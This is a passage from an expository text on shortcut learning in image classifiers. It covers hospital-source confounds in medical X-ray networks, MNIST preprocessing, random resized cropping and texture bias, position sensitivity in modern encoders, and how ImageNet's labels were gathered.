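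The Mount Sinai X-rays had no labels, so Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports by hand, fitted a logistic regression to the words and word pairs in them, and used it to label the remaining reports. This method marked pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility, which made it more liberal than the NIH software. In Indiana, curators read the reports.

A network trained on ChestX-ray14 therefore estimates, from the pixels, the probability that the software would find pneumonia in the report. This is quite different from the probability that the patient has pneumonia, because doctors diagnose pneumonia only when the symptoms also fit, and radiologists differ in how readily they mention it. Radiologists may also have information that is missing from the image. In a study of hip fractures described below, they had several images of each patient as well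 as other records, so some images labelled "fracture" may show no visible fracture.

Such errors do not average out when they differ by hospital. If radiologists at one hospital mention pneumonia as a possibility more often than those elsewhere, more of its X-rays get the pneumonia label. The traces its scanners leave in the images then predict the label, even if its patients are no sicker.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

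Zech and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested it on new patients. They measured performance by the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with the label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

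| Training pictures | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on data from a single hospital did worse at the other hospital than at its own. Neither network did significantly worse on the Indiana data, but those data contain only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a moderate drop.

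The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 on the NIH pictures and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai ones. The AUC measures how often a network ranks a picture with pneumonia above one without. In about seven out of ten such pairs in the pooled set, the picture with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A network can rank those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. When the researchers ranked pictures only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, they got an AUC of 0.861.

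Pooling doesn't seem to have hurt the network in Indiana, where it scored highest of the three. But it scored 0.815 there, and anyone who had seen only the pooled test would have expected 0.931.

The team trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. It correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. The metal tokens were strong clues, but the network could recognise the hospital without them. The team divided 100 NIH X-rays into a grid of 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the corners would not remove all the clues.

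These results show that a network could use the hospital to predict pneumonia, and the jump to 0.931 suggests that this one did. The best evidence comes from an experiment that varied only the link between hospital and disease. The team drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing each hospital's share of the cases, as the curator did with the cups and mugs.

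| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the two training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did on those hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better it did on the training hospitals, whichever had more pneumonia. Its scores in Indiana did not improve and appear to fall, but with 39 cases there the confidence intervals overlap. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that differing rates inflate internal scores than that they worsen performance elsewhere.

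### Hip fractures after matching

Another way to find out what a network uses is to change the test instead of the training. For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of them with a fracture. They also had 5 facts about each patient, such as age and a recent fall, and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the technician and whether the doctor marked the order as a priority.

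Their models, given only the picture, predicted all 19 of these variables better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its brand, 0.79 for priority and 0.78 for the fracture itself. A model that used only the hospital variables known when the picture was taken predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

The researchers then built test sets in which the patients without fractures increasingly resembled the 207 pictures with fractures in other respects.

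| How the team chose the pictures without fractures | Fracture AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

An AUC of 0.52 is statistically indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58. Matching may have selected harder comparisons, such as elderly patients with other hip problems, but a model that could usefully detect fractures should still have beaten chance. Matching on age and sex alone would have revealed almost nothing.

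The classifier's design made this outcome likely. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each picture to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through an encoder trained on ImageNet and kept only ten numbers, which gave the picture's position along the ten directions in which the embeddings varied most. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers, so much of the classifier's input was information about the scanner. The classifier also had only 572 pictures with fractures to learn from.

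Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had trained on emergency patients in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 before and after matching. Gale's group had twice as many training pictures, a fracture rate of 12% and partly hand-checked labels. Their system first located the hip joint, cropped the picture to it and kept the crop at 1024 by 1024 pixels. Fewer variables were available for matching in Adelaide, so the check was less thorough, but the scanner can have had little effect on a score of 0.99. A network can learn to recognise a fracture if the pixels show it clearly and the training set has enough examples.

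### COVID-19 and the markers in the corner

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. They had few positive X-rays, so they commonly took these from one source and the negative ones from another. Every difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly, as the phones did for the shampoo bottles.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a training set by combining 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, with the 112,120 X-rays of ChestX-ray14 as negatives. A second dataset looked safer because its positives and negatives all came from the Valencia region of Spain, though from different collections and periods. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

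*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) gives the scores from a later version of the study. The network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new pictures from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish ones. The network trained on the Spanish pictures had an AUC of 0.995 on new Spanish pictures and 0.70 on the first dataset. Nine other network designs showed a similar drop, including some built specifically for COVID-19.

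The drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the drop might have come from differences in how visible the disease was. X-rays in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish positives were patients with a positive laboratory test, whose lungs might look normal.

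The team edited the X-rays to find out what the networks relied on instead. They swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and, as a control, swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The positive X-ray's marker multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the negative one by about a million, and only four of the 1,000 random patches raised them more. The negative X-ray's marker cut the odds in the positive one by a factor of nearly 300, more than any random patch. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the X-ray, where positive patients' shoulders tended to be, multiplied the odds by about 700.

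The control shows that not just any edit of that size would have disrupted the network's output, although each of these figures comes from a single example. The networks may also have used some real signs of disease. When the researchers trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives, it clouded the lungs and changed the markers.

Testing at another hospital does not reveal every shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the beam had entered from the front or the back, even at hospitals they had not been trained on. If such a feature is linked to COVID-19 in both places, it raises the score in both, so part of the 0.76 may not reflect the state of the lungs. DeGrave and Janizek said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that each hospital in a study should supply both positive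 and negative cases. Zech and colleagues' experiment suggests that the proportions should also be similar across hospitals.

The people who assemble a collection can also keep some traces out. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in the three collections that medical professionals curated.

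### Race, beer and refried beans

Networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, which radiologists cannot do. In 2024, William Lotter investigated whether the way the X-ray is taken contributes to this. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that he found recording settings, such as the view, to be a major contributor. Lotter also reported that correcting for such factors reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of diagnostic networks to miss disease more often in some groups.

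View, the direction in which the X-ray beam passes through the body, can be linked to race because patients of different races do not get the same mix of X-rays. The beam usually enters from the back with a fixed machine and from the front with a portable one. In a dataset described in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), it entered from the back in 31.1% of Black patients' X-rays and 24.1% of white patients'. That difference alone would separate the two groups with an AUC of only about 0.54, so in such a dataset view could explain little of the high accuracy unless combined with other settings or anatomy. The paper also describes other features that changed as a network's score for Black race rose, including more conspicuous bones and collarbones lower relative to the top of the lungs. The position of the collarbones depends partly on posture,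 so it is hard to separate the effects of anatomy from those of how the X-ray was taken.

A network trained to predict race shows only that the information is available in the images. Sutariya and Petersen examined networks trained to diagnose disease, using only frontal views because of Lotter's findings. They trained on one American collection, MIMIC-CXR, then froze the encoder and fitted a classifier for race to its embeddings. The classifier's AUC was 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on a second collection, CheXpert. Cropping the images to the lungs left the AUC for race unchanged on MIMIC-CXR but lowered it to 0.59 on CheXpert, where the AUC for diagnosis hardly changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race on CheXpert further, to 0.57, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis to 0.696.

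Even those modest figures do not show that the networks used race in their diagnoses. Sutariya and Petersen cite earlier work in which diagnostic networks held about as much information on race as an encoder trained only on ImageNet, which has no medical labels that could be linked to race. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes a more direct test, checking whether the amount of such information in a model correlates with how unfairly it performs.

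Hill, Koback and Schilling, of the American hospital group Dartmouth Health, trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans or beer. An X-ray should not reveal either habit. Medical Independent (2025) gives the AUCs as 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a project with several clinical centres, and numbered more than 25,000 according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

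Predicting bean consumption serves as a control, because beans do not affect the knee in a way that could explain the result. In an earlier study of the same X-rays, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) predicted the clinical centre with over 95% accuracy and found that patients differed considerably between centres. Their diets may well differ too. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the models could also learn the year of an X-ray, and that when the team removed one clue, the models used another.

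Scanner differences may not fully explain the AUC of 0.73. Men and women differ in how much beer they drink and in the size of their knees, so some of the predictive signal may come from the patient's body rather than from how the image was collected. The result is stronger evidence that an AUC of 0.73 can arise without any medical connection than it is evidence that scanner differences produced it.

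### Mammograms from three collections

Scanners and networks have changed since 2018, but images still carry traces of their source. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) used three collections of breast X-rays. One came from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, where nearly all the women were healthy. The other two, one of scanned American films and one of digital Chinese images, contained only abnormal cases.

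The researchers processed every picture the same way, cropping it to the breast, blacking out the background and any markers, and rescaling the brightness to the same range. They then ran the pictures through a frozen encoder trained on mammograms and fitted a linear probe to predict which collection each one came from. The probe's average AUC was 0.9998, so the processing had not removed the trace of the source.

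In the main experiment, the probe classified screening pictures as suspicious or normal. Trained on the Canadian pictures alone, it had an AUC of 0.737 on new Canadian pictures. Adding the Chinese abnormal cases to its training set lowered the AUC to 0.644, adding the American ones lowered it to 0.640, and adding both lowered it to 0.620. At a fixed threshold, the share of suspicious pictures it detected fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%.

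Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues argue that the extra cases pushed the classifier towards detecting the source of a picture. Every foreign picture was abnormal, so the source was a strong clue to the label. But a classifier that relied on the source should have done extremely well on a test set that also included foreign pictures, as the pooled pneumonia network did on its pooled test set. The team ran three such tests, and the AUC was only about 0.65 in each. A simpler explanation is that the foreign cases were mostly obvious cancers, so the probe learned little from them about the subtle findings in a screening programme. The study shows that the trace of the source survives careful processing, but not that it caused the loss.

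A classifier's performance does not always drop sharply at a new hospital. In Sutariya and Petersen's study, the unmodified diagnostic network had an AUC of 0.764 on the collection it was trained on and 0.742 on the other collection. Because all its training images came from one collection, it could not learn to rely on differences between collections, although differences between wards and machines remained.

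### When the scanner is legitimate evidence

A doctor who hears that a patient was too ill to leave the ward will rightly think pneumonia more likely, and signs that an X-ray came from a portable scanner carry the same information. If a network's task is to estimate the probability of disease given the image, it is not a mistake to use them. Badgeley and colleagues accept this for a system that makes the diagnosis on its own. Their best fracture model combined the image with patient and hospital variables and reached an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the image alone.

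Recognising the scanner helps a classifier only while the hospital keeps sending the same kinds of patients to the same machines, and only when the patients being compared were scanned on different machines. In a ward where one portable machine takes every picture, its trace is the same for everyone and cannot help to decide which patient has pneumonia. This is why the pooled pneumonia network had no advantage within any single hospital, where it did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone.

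A radiologist who uses the network's score may count the same evidence twice. The radiologist already knows that the patient is 80 and has had a fall, and may treat the score as independent evidence from the bone when it partly reflects those facts. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient variables as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, but the AUC measures only how well the patients are ranked. Double counting can also make the combined probability far too high or too low, which matters when a doctor is deciding whether to order another scan.

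When a network is moved to another hospital, its predicted probabilities may be wrong even if it still ranks patients correctly. The pneumonia network from Mount Sinai gave probabilities that were much too high for NIH patients, and the NIH network gave probabilities that were much too low at Mount Sinai. The correction of Saerens and colleagues fixes this if only the disease rate differs, but not if a trace is linked to disease differently at the new hospital. For example, a network that has learned that Konica Minolta pictures come from the sicker patients on the wards will overestimate the risk of outpatients at a hospital that uses those machines for them. It would make the same mistake at Mount Sinai if the two departments exchanged machines.

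Some shortcuts work at every hospital but have little medical use. Doctors treat a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) by inserting a chest tube, and many ChestX-ray14 images labelled pneumothorax show the tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the trapped air. Such a network could score well wherever doctors use chest tubes, but in an emergency department it might miss patients who have not yet been treated.

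## Cropping, from MNIST digits to photographs

Several of the X-ray teams cropped their pictures to remove clues about the hospital, with mixed results. Cropping also affects what a classifier learns more directly, because it sets where the object sits in the frame, how large it looks and how much of its surroundings the network sees. The clearest example is MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits that researchers have used to test classifiers since 1994.

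### Centring the digits

Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges built MNIST from a larger collection published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In that collection, 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and 500 high-school students wrote the test digits, which were much harder to classify. The researchers wanted the same mix of writers in both of their sets, so they put the digits of 250 students in each and added employees' digits until each had 60,000. They released only 10,000 of the test digits, and the other 50,000 disappeared.

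The NIST scans are black and white, at 128 by 128 pixels. MNIST's makers scaled each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, using shades of grey to smooth the edges. They then placed the box in a 28 by 28 pixel image so that the digit's centre of mass, the average position of its ink, fell in the middle. A 7 has much of its ink in the top stroke, so its centre of mass usually lies above the middle of the box, and centring moves the digit down a little.

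MNIST's published description left out how the makers cropped the scans, dealt with stray marks and rounded the centre of mass. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, worked out the missing steps by trial and error. Their first attempt, based on the description and some old resizing code, produced one zero too many and one eight too few, and its images matched the originals too loosely for them to pair up individual digits. They found a few certain pairs, such as the lightest zero in each set, and adjusted their code until the grey edge pixels agreed. A program could then pair most of the digits, and they used the worst matches to decide what to fix next. The extra zero turned out to be a duplicate that MNIST's makers had removed. In the final version, QMNIST, all but 147 of the 60,000 training digits line up with the originals, and those 147 are off by one pixel.

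Yadav and Bottou also found traces of the original software. A flaw in the resizing code left a faint repeating pattern inside thick strokes, and a rounding error put the average centre of mass half a pixel away from the middle of the picture. That offset presumably affects all ten digits alike, so it cannot help a network tell a 3 from an 8. Yet they report that networks trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test set, so, as with exposure, a pipeline step can affect accuracy without being associated with any label.

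For 25 years, researchers had repeatedly chosen methods by their scores on the same 10,000 pictures. The recovered digits made it possible to check the results from that period.

| Classifier trained on MNIST | Error on the published 10,000 | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| LeNet-5, a 1990s convolutional network | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
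| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |

Errors were slightly higher on the recovered digits, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Yadav and Bottou conclude that overuse of the test set has done much less harm than people feared. Even the small increase may have arisen because the published digits were easier, not because of overuse. Only 48 Census employees wrote 4,999 of the published test digits, which are very clean, and an easier sample would lower every classifier's error rate.

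### What centred digits leave unlearned

A classifier's target, p(y | x), is defined only for pictures that the data collection pipeline can produce. MNIST's pipeline never puts a digit in a corner, so a network that can recognise digits anywhere in the picture does no better on the training loss than one that can recognise them only in the middle.

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) altered the test digits in 15 ways that left them readable to people. A simple convolutional network scored 99.22% on the ordinary test set and 56.33% on shifted digits, its worst result. It scored 96.01% on rescaled digits and 93.73% on rotated ones. After further training on shifted digits, it classified them with 99.07% accuracy, so the network could learn the task, but the original training set had not required it to.

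A convolutional network can depend on where a digit appears, even though it applies the same filters all over the picture. When the digit moves, the filters' responses move with it, but the layers that turn those responses into class scores can still depend on where they occur. To test this, Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, placed small pictures of digits, clothes and other objects at the left edge of a black canvas and trained seven networks until they classified at least 95% correctly. They then tested the networks with the same pictures moved around the canvas. Without pretraining, AlexNet and VGG16 did no better than guessing, and only DenseNet-121 did well on most of the datasets.

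Networks pretrained on ImageNet always did better at the new positions. Biscione and Bowers suspected that this came from the random crops used in ImageNet training, which show the same object in many places. They tested this by replacing ImageNet with simple pictures scattered over the whole canvas, and in most cases the networks then recognised other objects well above chance at positions where they had never seen them. Later training could weaken this ability. Networks trained on 3D objects all over the canvas, and then on the same objects in one place only, fell from at least 95% accuracy to 79.56% when the objects appeared all over it again.

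### Position clues in photographs

Photographers centre their subjects too, though less strictly than MNIST's makers did. Lenses also leave clues to position, because glass bends different colours by different amounts. In many cameras, the green part of the picture comes out slightly smaller than the red and blue parts. This chromatic aberration leaves green and purple fringes that show the direction of the lens's centre.

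Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, discovered by accident that a network can use these fringes. They trained an encoder without labels by giving it two patches of a photograph and having it predict where the second lay among the eight positions around the first. They hoped this would force the network to recognise objects, for example by learning that an ear belongs above a cheek. They left a gap between the patches and shifted each one by a few pixels so that the network could not solve the task by matching lines that crossed the border. Even so, the network matched some patches to others from the same part of the frame, regardless of what they showed.

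So the team trained a network to predict where in a photograph a single patch came from. It did poorly on most photographs, but on the 10% where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the middle. Any method would look better if judged only on its best tenth, so the more informative result is that the error on the best tenth rose to 0.321 when the researchers removed the colour difference between green and magenta, a change people can barely see.

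In 2021, Van Hoorick and Vondrick, in *Dissecting Image Crops*, used this nuisance to detect cropped photographs. They collected about 700,000 Flickr photographs that appeared to be uncropped, and cropped half of them at random to between 50% and 90% of their original width and height. They also resized all the pictures at random so that size would not reveal which were cropped. One network received 16 small patches at high resolution, where lens flaws are visible. Another received a thumbnail of the whole picture, which shows features of the composition, such as a face cut in half.

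The patch network placed a patch in the correct cell of a 4 by 4 grid about 21% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. It was most accurate on detailed patches with visible fringes. Its accuracy also improved when the researchers exaggerated real lens flaws, either by shrinking the green channel slightly or by darkening the edges of the picture, as many lenses do. This is good evidence that the network uses such flaws.

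| Test pictures | Both networks | Thumbnail only | Patches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | 86% | 79% | 77% |
| Flickr without people | 81% | 75% | 73% |
| Phone, held upright | 80% | 72% | 76% |
| Phone, tilted | 71% | 58% | 70% |
| Phone, smooth surfaces | 50% | 51% | 55% |

The table gives the share of pictures that the networks correctly identified as cropped or uncropped, where guessing would score 50%. Sixteen people who judged 100 of the Flickr pictures were right 67% of the time. Tilting the phone lowered the thumbnail network's accuracy much more than the patch network's, which is consistent with the thumbnail network depending on how people usually compose pictures. The phone sets contain between 15 and 127 pictures each, so the exact scores on them are uncertain.

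These networks were trained only to predict position or detect cropping, so, like the probes for camera make, they do not show that a classifier uses the clues. Van Hoorick and Vondrick think self-supervised encoders trained on crops probably pick up some of the same clues, but they did not test any such encoders.

### Random resized cropping

MNIST's makers cropped each scan once, so everyone who trains on the collection gets the same centred digits. Most people who train on photographs also crop them at random during training. Each time a photograph comes up, the program cuts out a different piece but keeps the label, which trains the network to give the same answer when an object's position and size vary. Random crops still can't restore anything the photographer left out of the frame.

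The usual method is called random resized cropping. With the standard ImageNet settings, which *Spatial Consistency Loss for Training Multi-Label Classifiers from Single-Label Annotations* (2022) lists, it works as follows:

1. Draw a share of the photograph's area, anywhere from 8% to 100%.
2. Draw a ratio of width to height between 3:4 and 4:3.
3. Cut out a rectangle with that area and shape at a random position.
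4. Resize it to 224 by 224 pixels, stretching it if necessary.
5. Mirror it left to right, or leave it as it is, at random.

In testing, the program resizes the photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels and takes the middle 224 by 224.

A crop keeps the photograph's label even when it misses the labelled object. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) describes a photograph labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence. A crop of the barn alone is still labelled "ox", so the network's best output for it includes some probability of "ox". This is correct under the conditional-probability reading, because such crops do come from photographs with that label. Across 100 random crops of each ImageNet test photograph, only 23.5% had an overlap of more than half with the box around the object, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. Not all of the remaining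 crops miss the object, because even a crop of the whole photograph scores low if the object is small.

Random resized cropping has a further side effect, which Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, worked out. Suppose a photograph is 500 pixels square and shows a mug 100 pixels wide. If a training crop covers a quarter of the area, it is 250 pixels square, and resizing it to 224 makes the mug 90 pixels wide. In testing, the whole photograph shrinks to 256 pixels and the mug is only 51 pixels wide, or 0.57 times as large. In general, if the crop's side is σ times the photograph's,

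size in testing / size in training = σ × 256/224.

When the area share is equally likely to be anything from 8% to 100%, σ averages about 0.71 and the ratio is about 0.8. On average, objects therefore look about a fifth smaller in testing than in training.

Networks have no built-in way to allow for a change of size, so the team enlarged the test pictures. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels scored 77.0% on ImageNet with 224-pixel test pictures and 78.4% with 288-pixel ones. Bigger pictures also change the values that reach the network's last layers, so the team briefly retrained those layers at the new size. This raised the best score to 79.0%, at 384 pixels.

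Most of the gain came from the mismatch in object size rather than from the extra detail in larger pictures. Touvron and colleagues tested this by training a network with random crops of a fixed size, which move the object without zooming in on it. Its accuracy rose only from 74.6% at 224 pixels to 75.2% at 256, and fell to 71.7% at 384, where the network trained with random resized crops still scored 77.7% without retraining. That network was also 2.4 points more accurate at 224 pixels, which shows why people keep using random resized cropping despite its side effect.

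### Texture and shape

Small crops often cut through an object's outline but leave plenty of its surface. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, suspected that this teaches networks to rely on texture. They used 1,200 pictures in which Robert Geirhos's team had given one object the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. Geirhos's team had found that people usually named the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet usually named the texture. A network's *shape bias* is the share of its answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture.

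| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

All four networks had a higher shape bias but lower ImageNet accuracy when trained on centre crops. Centre crops also give a network less varied pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of losing outlines. A closer test kept the random crops and raised their minimum area in steps from 8% to 64% of the photograph. Shape bias again increased and ImageNet accuracy again fell.

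Even with centre crops, every network favoured texture over shape, so random cropping strengthens this preference but does not create it. Changes to colour, blur and noise, which also reduce camera traces, had a larger combined effect, raising the ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 36.1%. Limiting the crops to at least 64% of the image area raised it further to 48.7%, and stronger alterations with longer training raised it to 62.2%. That last network scored 71.1% on ImageNet, down from 76.6%, but 30.5% on sketches of the same classes, up from 22.4%.

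Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, which made up about 40% of the standard ResNet-50's answers. It named the shape in 11.7% of the pictures and the texture in 48.4%. People named the texture in only 14.2% of these pictures when asked to, so their preference for shape may partly reflect how the pictures were made. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) avoided such conflicts between cues by suppressing shape, texture or colour and measuring how much performance fell. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on *local shape*, the form of small parts, and that modern training methods and designs reduce this reliance considerably.

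The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. A crop that cuts off half a dog removes its outline but keeps the shape of an ear or a paw, so random crops could favour local shape as well as texture. Local shape and texture are both properties of the object, not artefacts of the pipeline, but how much a network uses them instead of the whole outline still depends partly on a cropping setting.

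### Position in current encoders

Image encoders remain sensitive to position even when trained with random cropping. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the test crop by one pixel, so that one column of pixels left the frame and another entered. At least one such shift changed a picture's nearest neighbour among 1,300 others of the same class for 43% of pictures in an OpenCLIP model and 38% in DINOv2. The predicted class changed much less often. The worst one-pixel shift changed it for 15% of pictures with OpenCLIP and 7% with DINOv2, and a random one for 6% and 2%.

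Larger displacements matter more. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 CLIP-family models on photographs of an object on, under or beside a table or chair. The models had to choose the caption that named both the object and the furniture, over captions that named only one of them or something else. Every model did worse when the object was under or beside the furniture, where it was usually away from the middle of the photograph. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 76.7% for the larger OpenAI CLIP model, from 97.1% to 69.6% for a SigLIP model, and from 65.7% to 10.5% for a small OpenCLIP model.

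An object under a table may also look smaller or darker than one on top of it. Chew and colleagues therefore pasted small pictures of a fixed size onto textured backgrounds, either in the middle or near the edge, and a gap between the two positions remained. In the examples they examined, the encoder's representations of individual patches still covered the off-centre object, but the summary that becomes the embedding drew mostly on the middle of the image. Photographers' habit of centring their subjects is a plausible cause. But the team did not train a model on off-centre photographs, so they cannot rule out the network's design as the cause.

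The design clearly matters in DINOv3, a recent self-supervised transformer. Transformers need a *positional encoding*, a signal that marks where each patch lies. *INSID3* (2026) found that DINOv3's patch embeddings tend to match others at the same place in the frame, regardless of content, and that this happens much less in DINOv2, which uses a different encoding. According to *What DINO saw* (2026), an encoding called ALiBi also reduces such bias. Position can be informative in ordinary photographs, where the sky is usually at the top, but not in microscope pictures of a material, where the same grain may lie anywhere. *AutoRASOR* (2026), which describes an automated electron microscope, reports that DINOv3's bias is harmful in such pictures and weaker in the earlier layers.

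A classifier's accuracy also depends on how much background a crop leaves. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) tested ImageNet models on 96,051 tight crops around single objects, which on average covered a third of the photograph. Widening the crops as far as possible without touching another marked object raised accuracy by about 10%. Some of that gain may come from easier pictures, because the wider set left out objects whose boxes overlapped. But supervised ImageNet models train on whole scenes, and a tight crop removes surroundings that help predict the label.

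## How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet's makers found the photograph of an ox, a barn and a fence by searching the web for oxen, so it had the label "ox" before any annotator saw it. Annotators decided only whether to keep the picture.

### From WordNet to search results

WordNet, the source of ImageNet's categories, groups words with the same meaning into sets called *synsets* and gives each set a short definition. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) planned to illustrate most of WordNet's 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 photographs each. Some of these nouns name things that a camera can't show. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) note that the full collection included "debtor" and "snob", and search engines return pictures for those words too. In 2021 a revised version cut the categories of people from 2,832 to 158.

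For the first competition, in 2010, the organisers drew 1,000 synsets at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. They swapped some in later years, and in 2012 they replaced 90 with dog breeds. No synset was supposed to be a subtype of another.

To find pictures of whippets, ImageNet's makers queried several search engines with "whippet". They also tried "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", because "dog" and "greyhound" appear in WordNet's definition of whippet and name broader categories. They repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so they gathered more than 10,000 candidates for the average synset. The competition's validation and test pictures came from later searches of the same kind.

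### One class at a time

The annotators worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw a grid of candidate images, the definition of one synset and a link to Wikipedia, and picked out every image that contained the object, even if the scene was cluttered. They did not know what the other classes were and could not suggest a better label. Beyer and colleagues give the examples of a feather boa accepted as "quill" and a school bus accepted as "passenger car". Both labels look acceptable on their own, but ImageNet also has the classes "feather boa" and "school bus".

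Some synsets needed more votes than others. At least ten people voted on a first sample of pictures from each synset, and the makers used those votes to estimate how likely a given result was to be right. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. People then voted on each remaining picture until this probability passed a set threshold.

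In the selection formula, s(x, y) is now the chance that annotators accept the picture x for the search word y. If they are equally likely to accept a picture as "laptop" and as "notebook", s cancels, and how often such pictures end up with each label depends only on how often the search engines return them for each word.

Deng and colleagues had an independent group check pictures from 80 synsets at each level of the mammal and vehicle hierarchies, and found 99.7% of the labels correct. Russakovsky and colleagues found five errors in 1,500 of the competition's test pictures, so 99.7% of those labels were correct too. But if the checkers also judged each label by itself, they would have accepted "quill" as the label for the feather boa.

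### Asking about every plausible label

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) tested which labels people accept when asked the yes-or-no question. They took 10,000 validation pictures, ten from each class, and collected the five classes that each of ten models rated most likely for each picture. Together with the official label, this gave about 14 different labels per picture.

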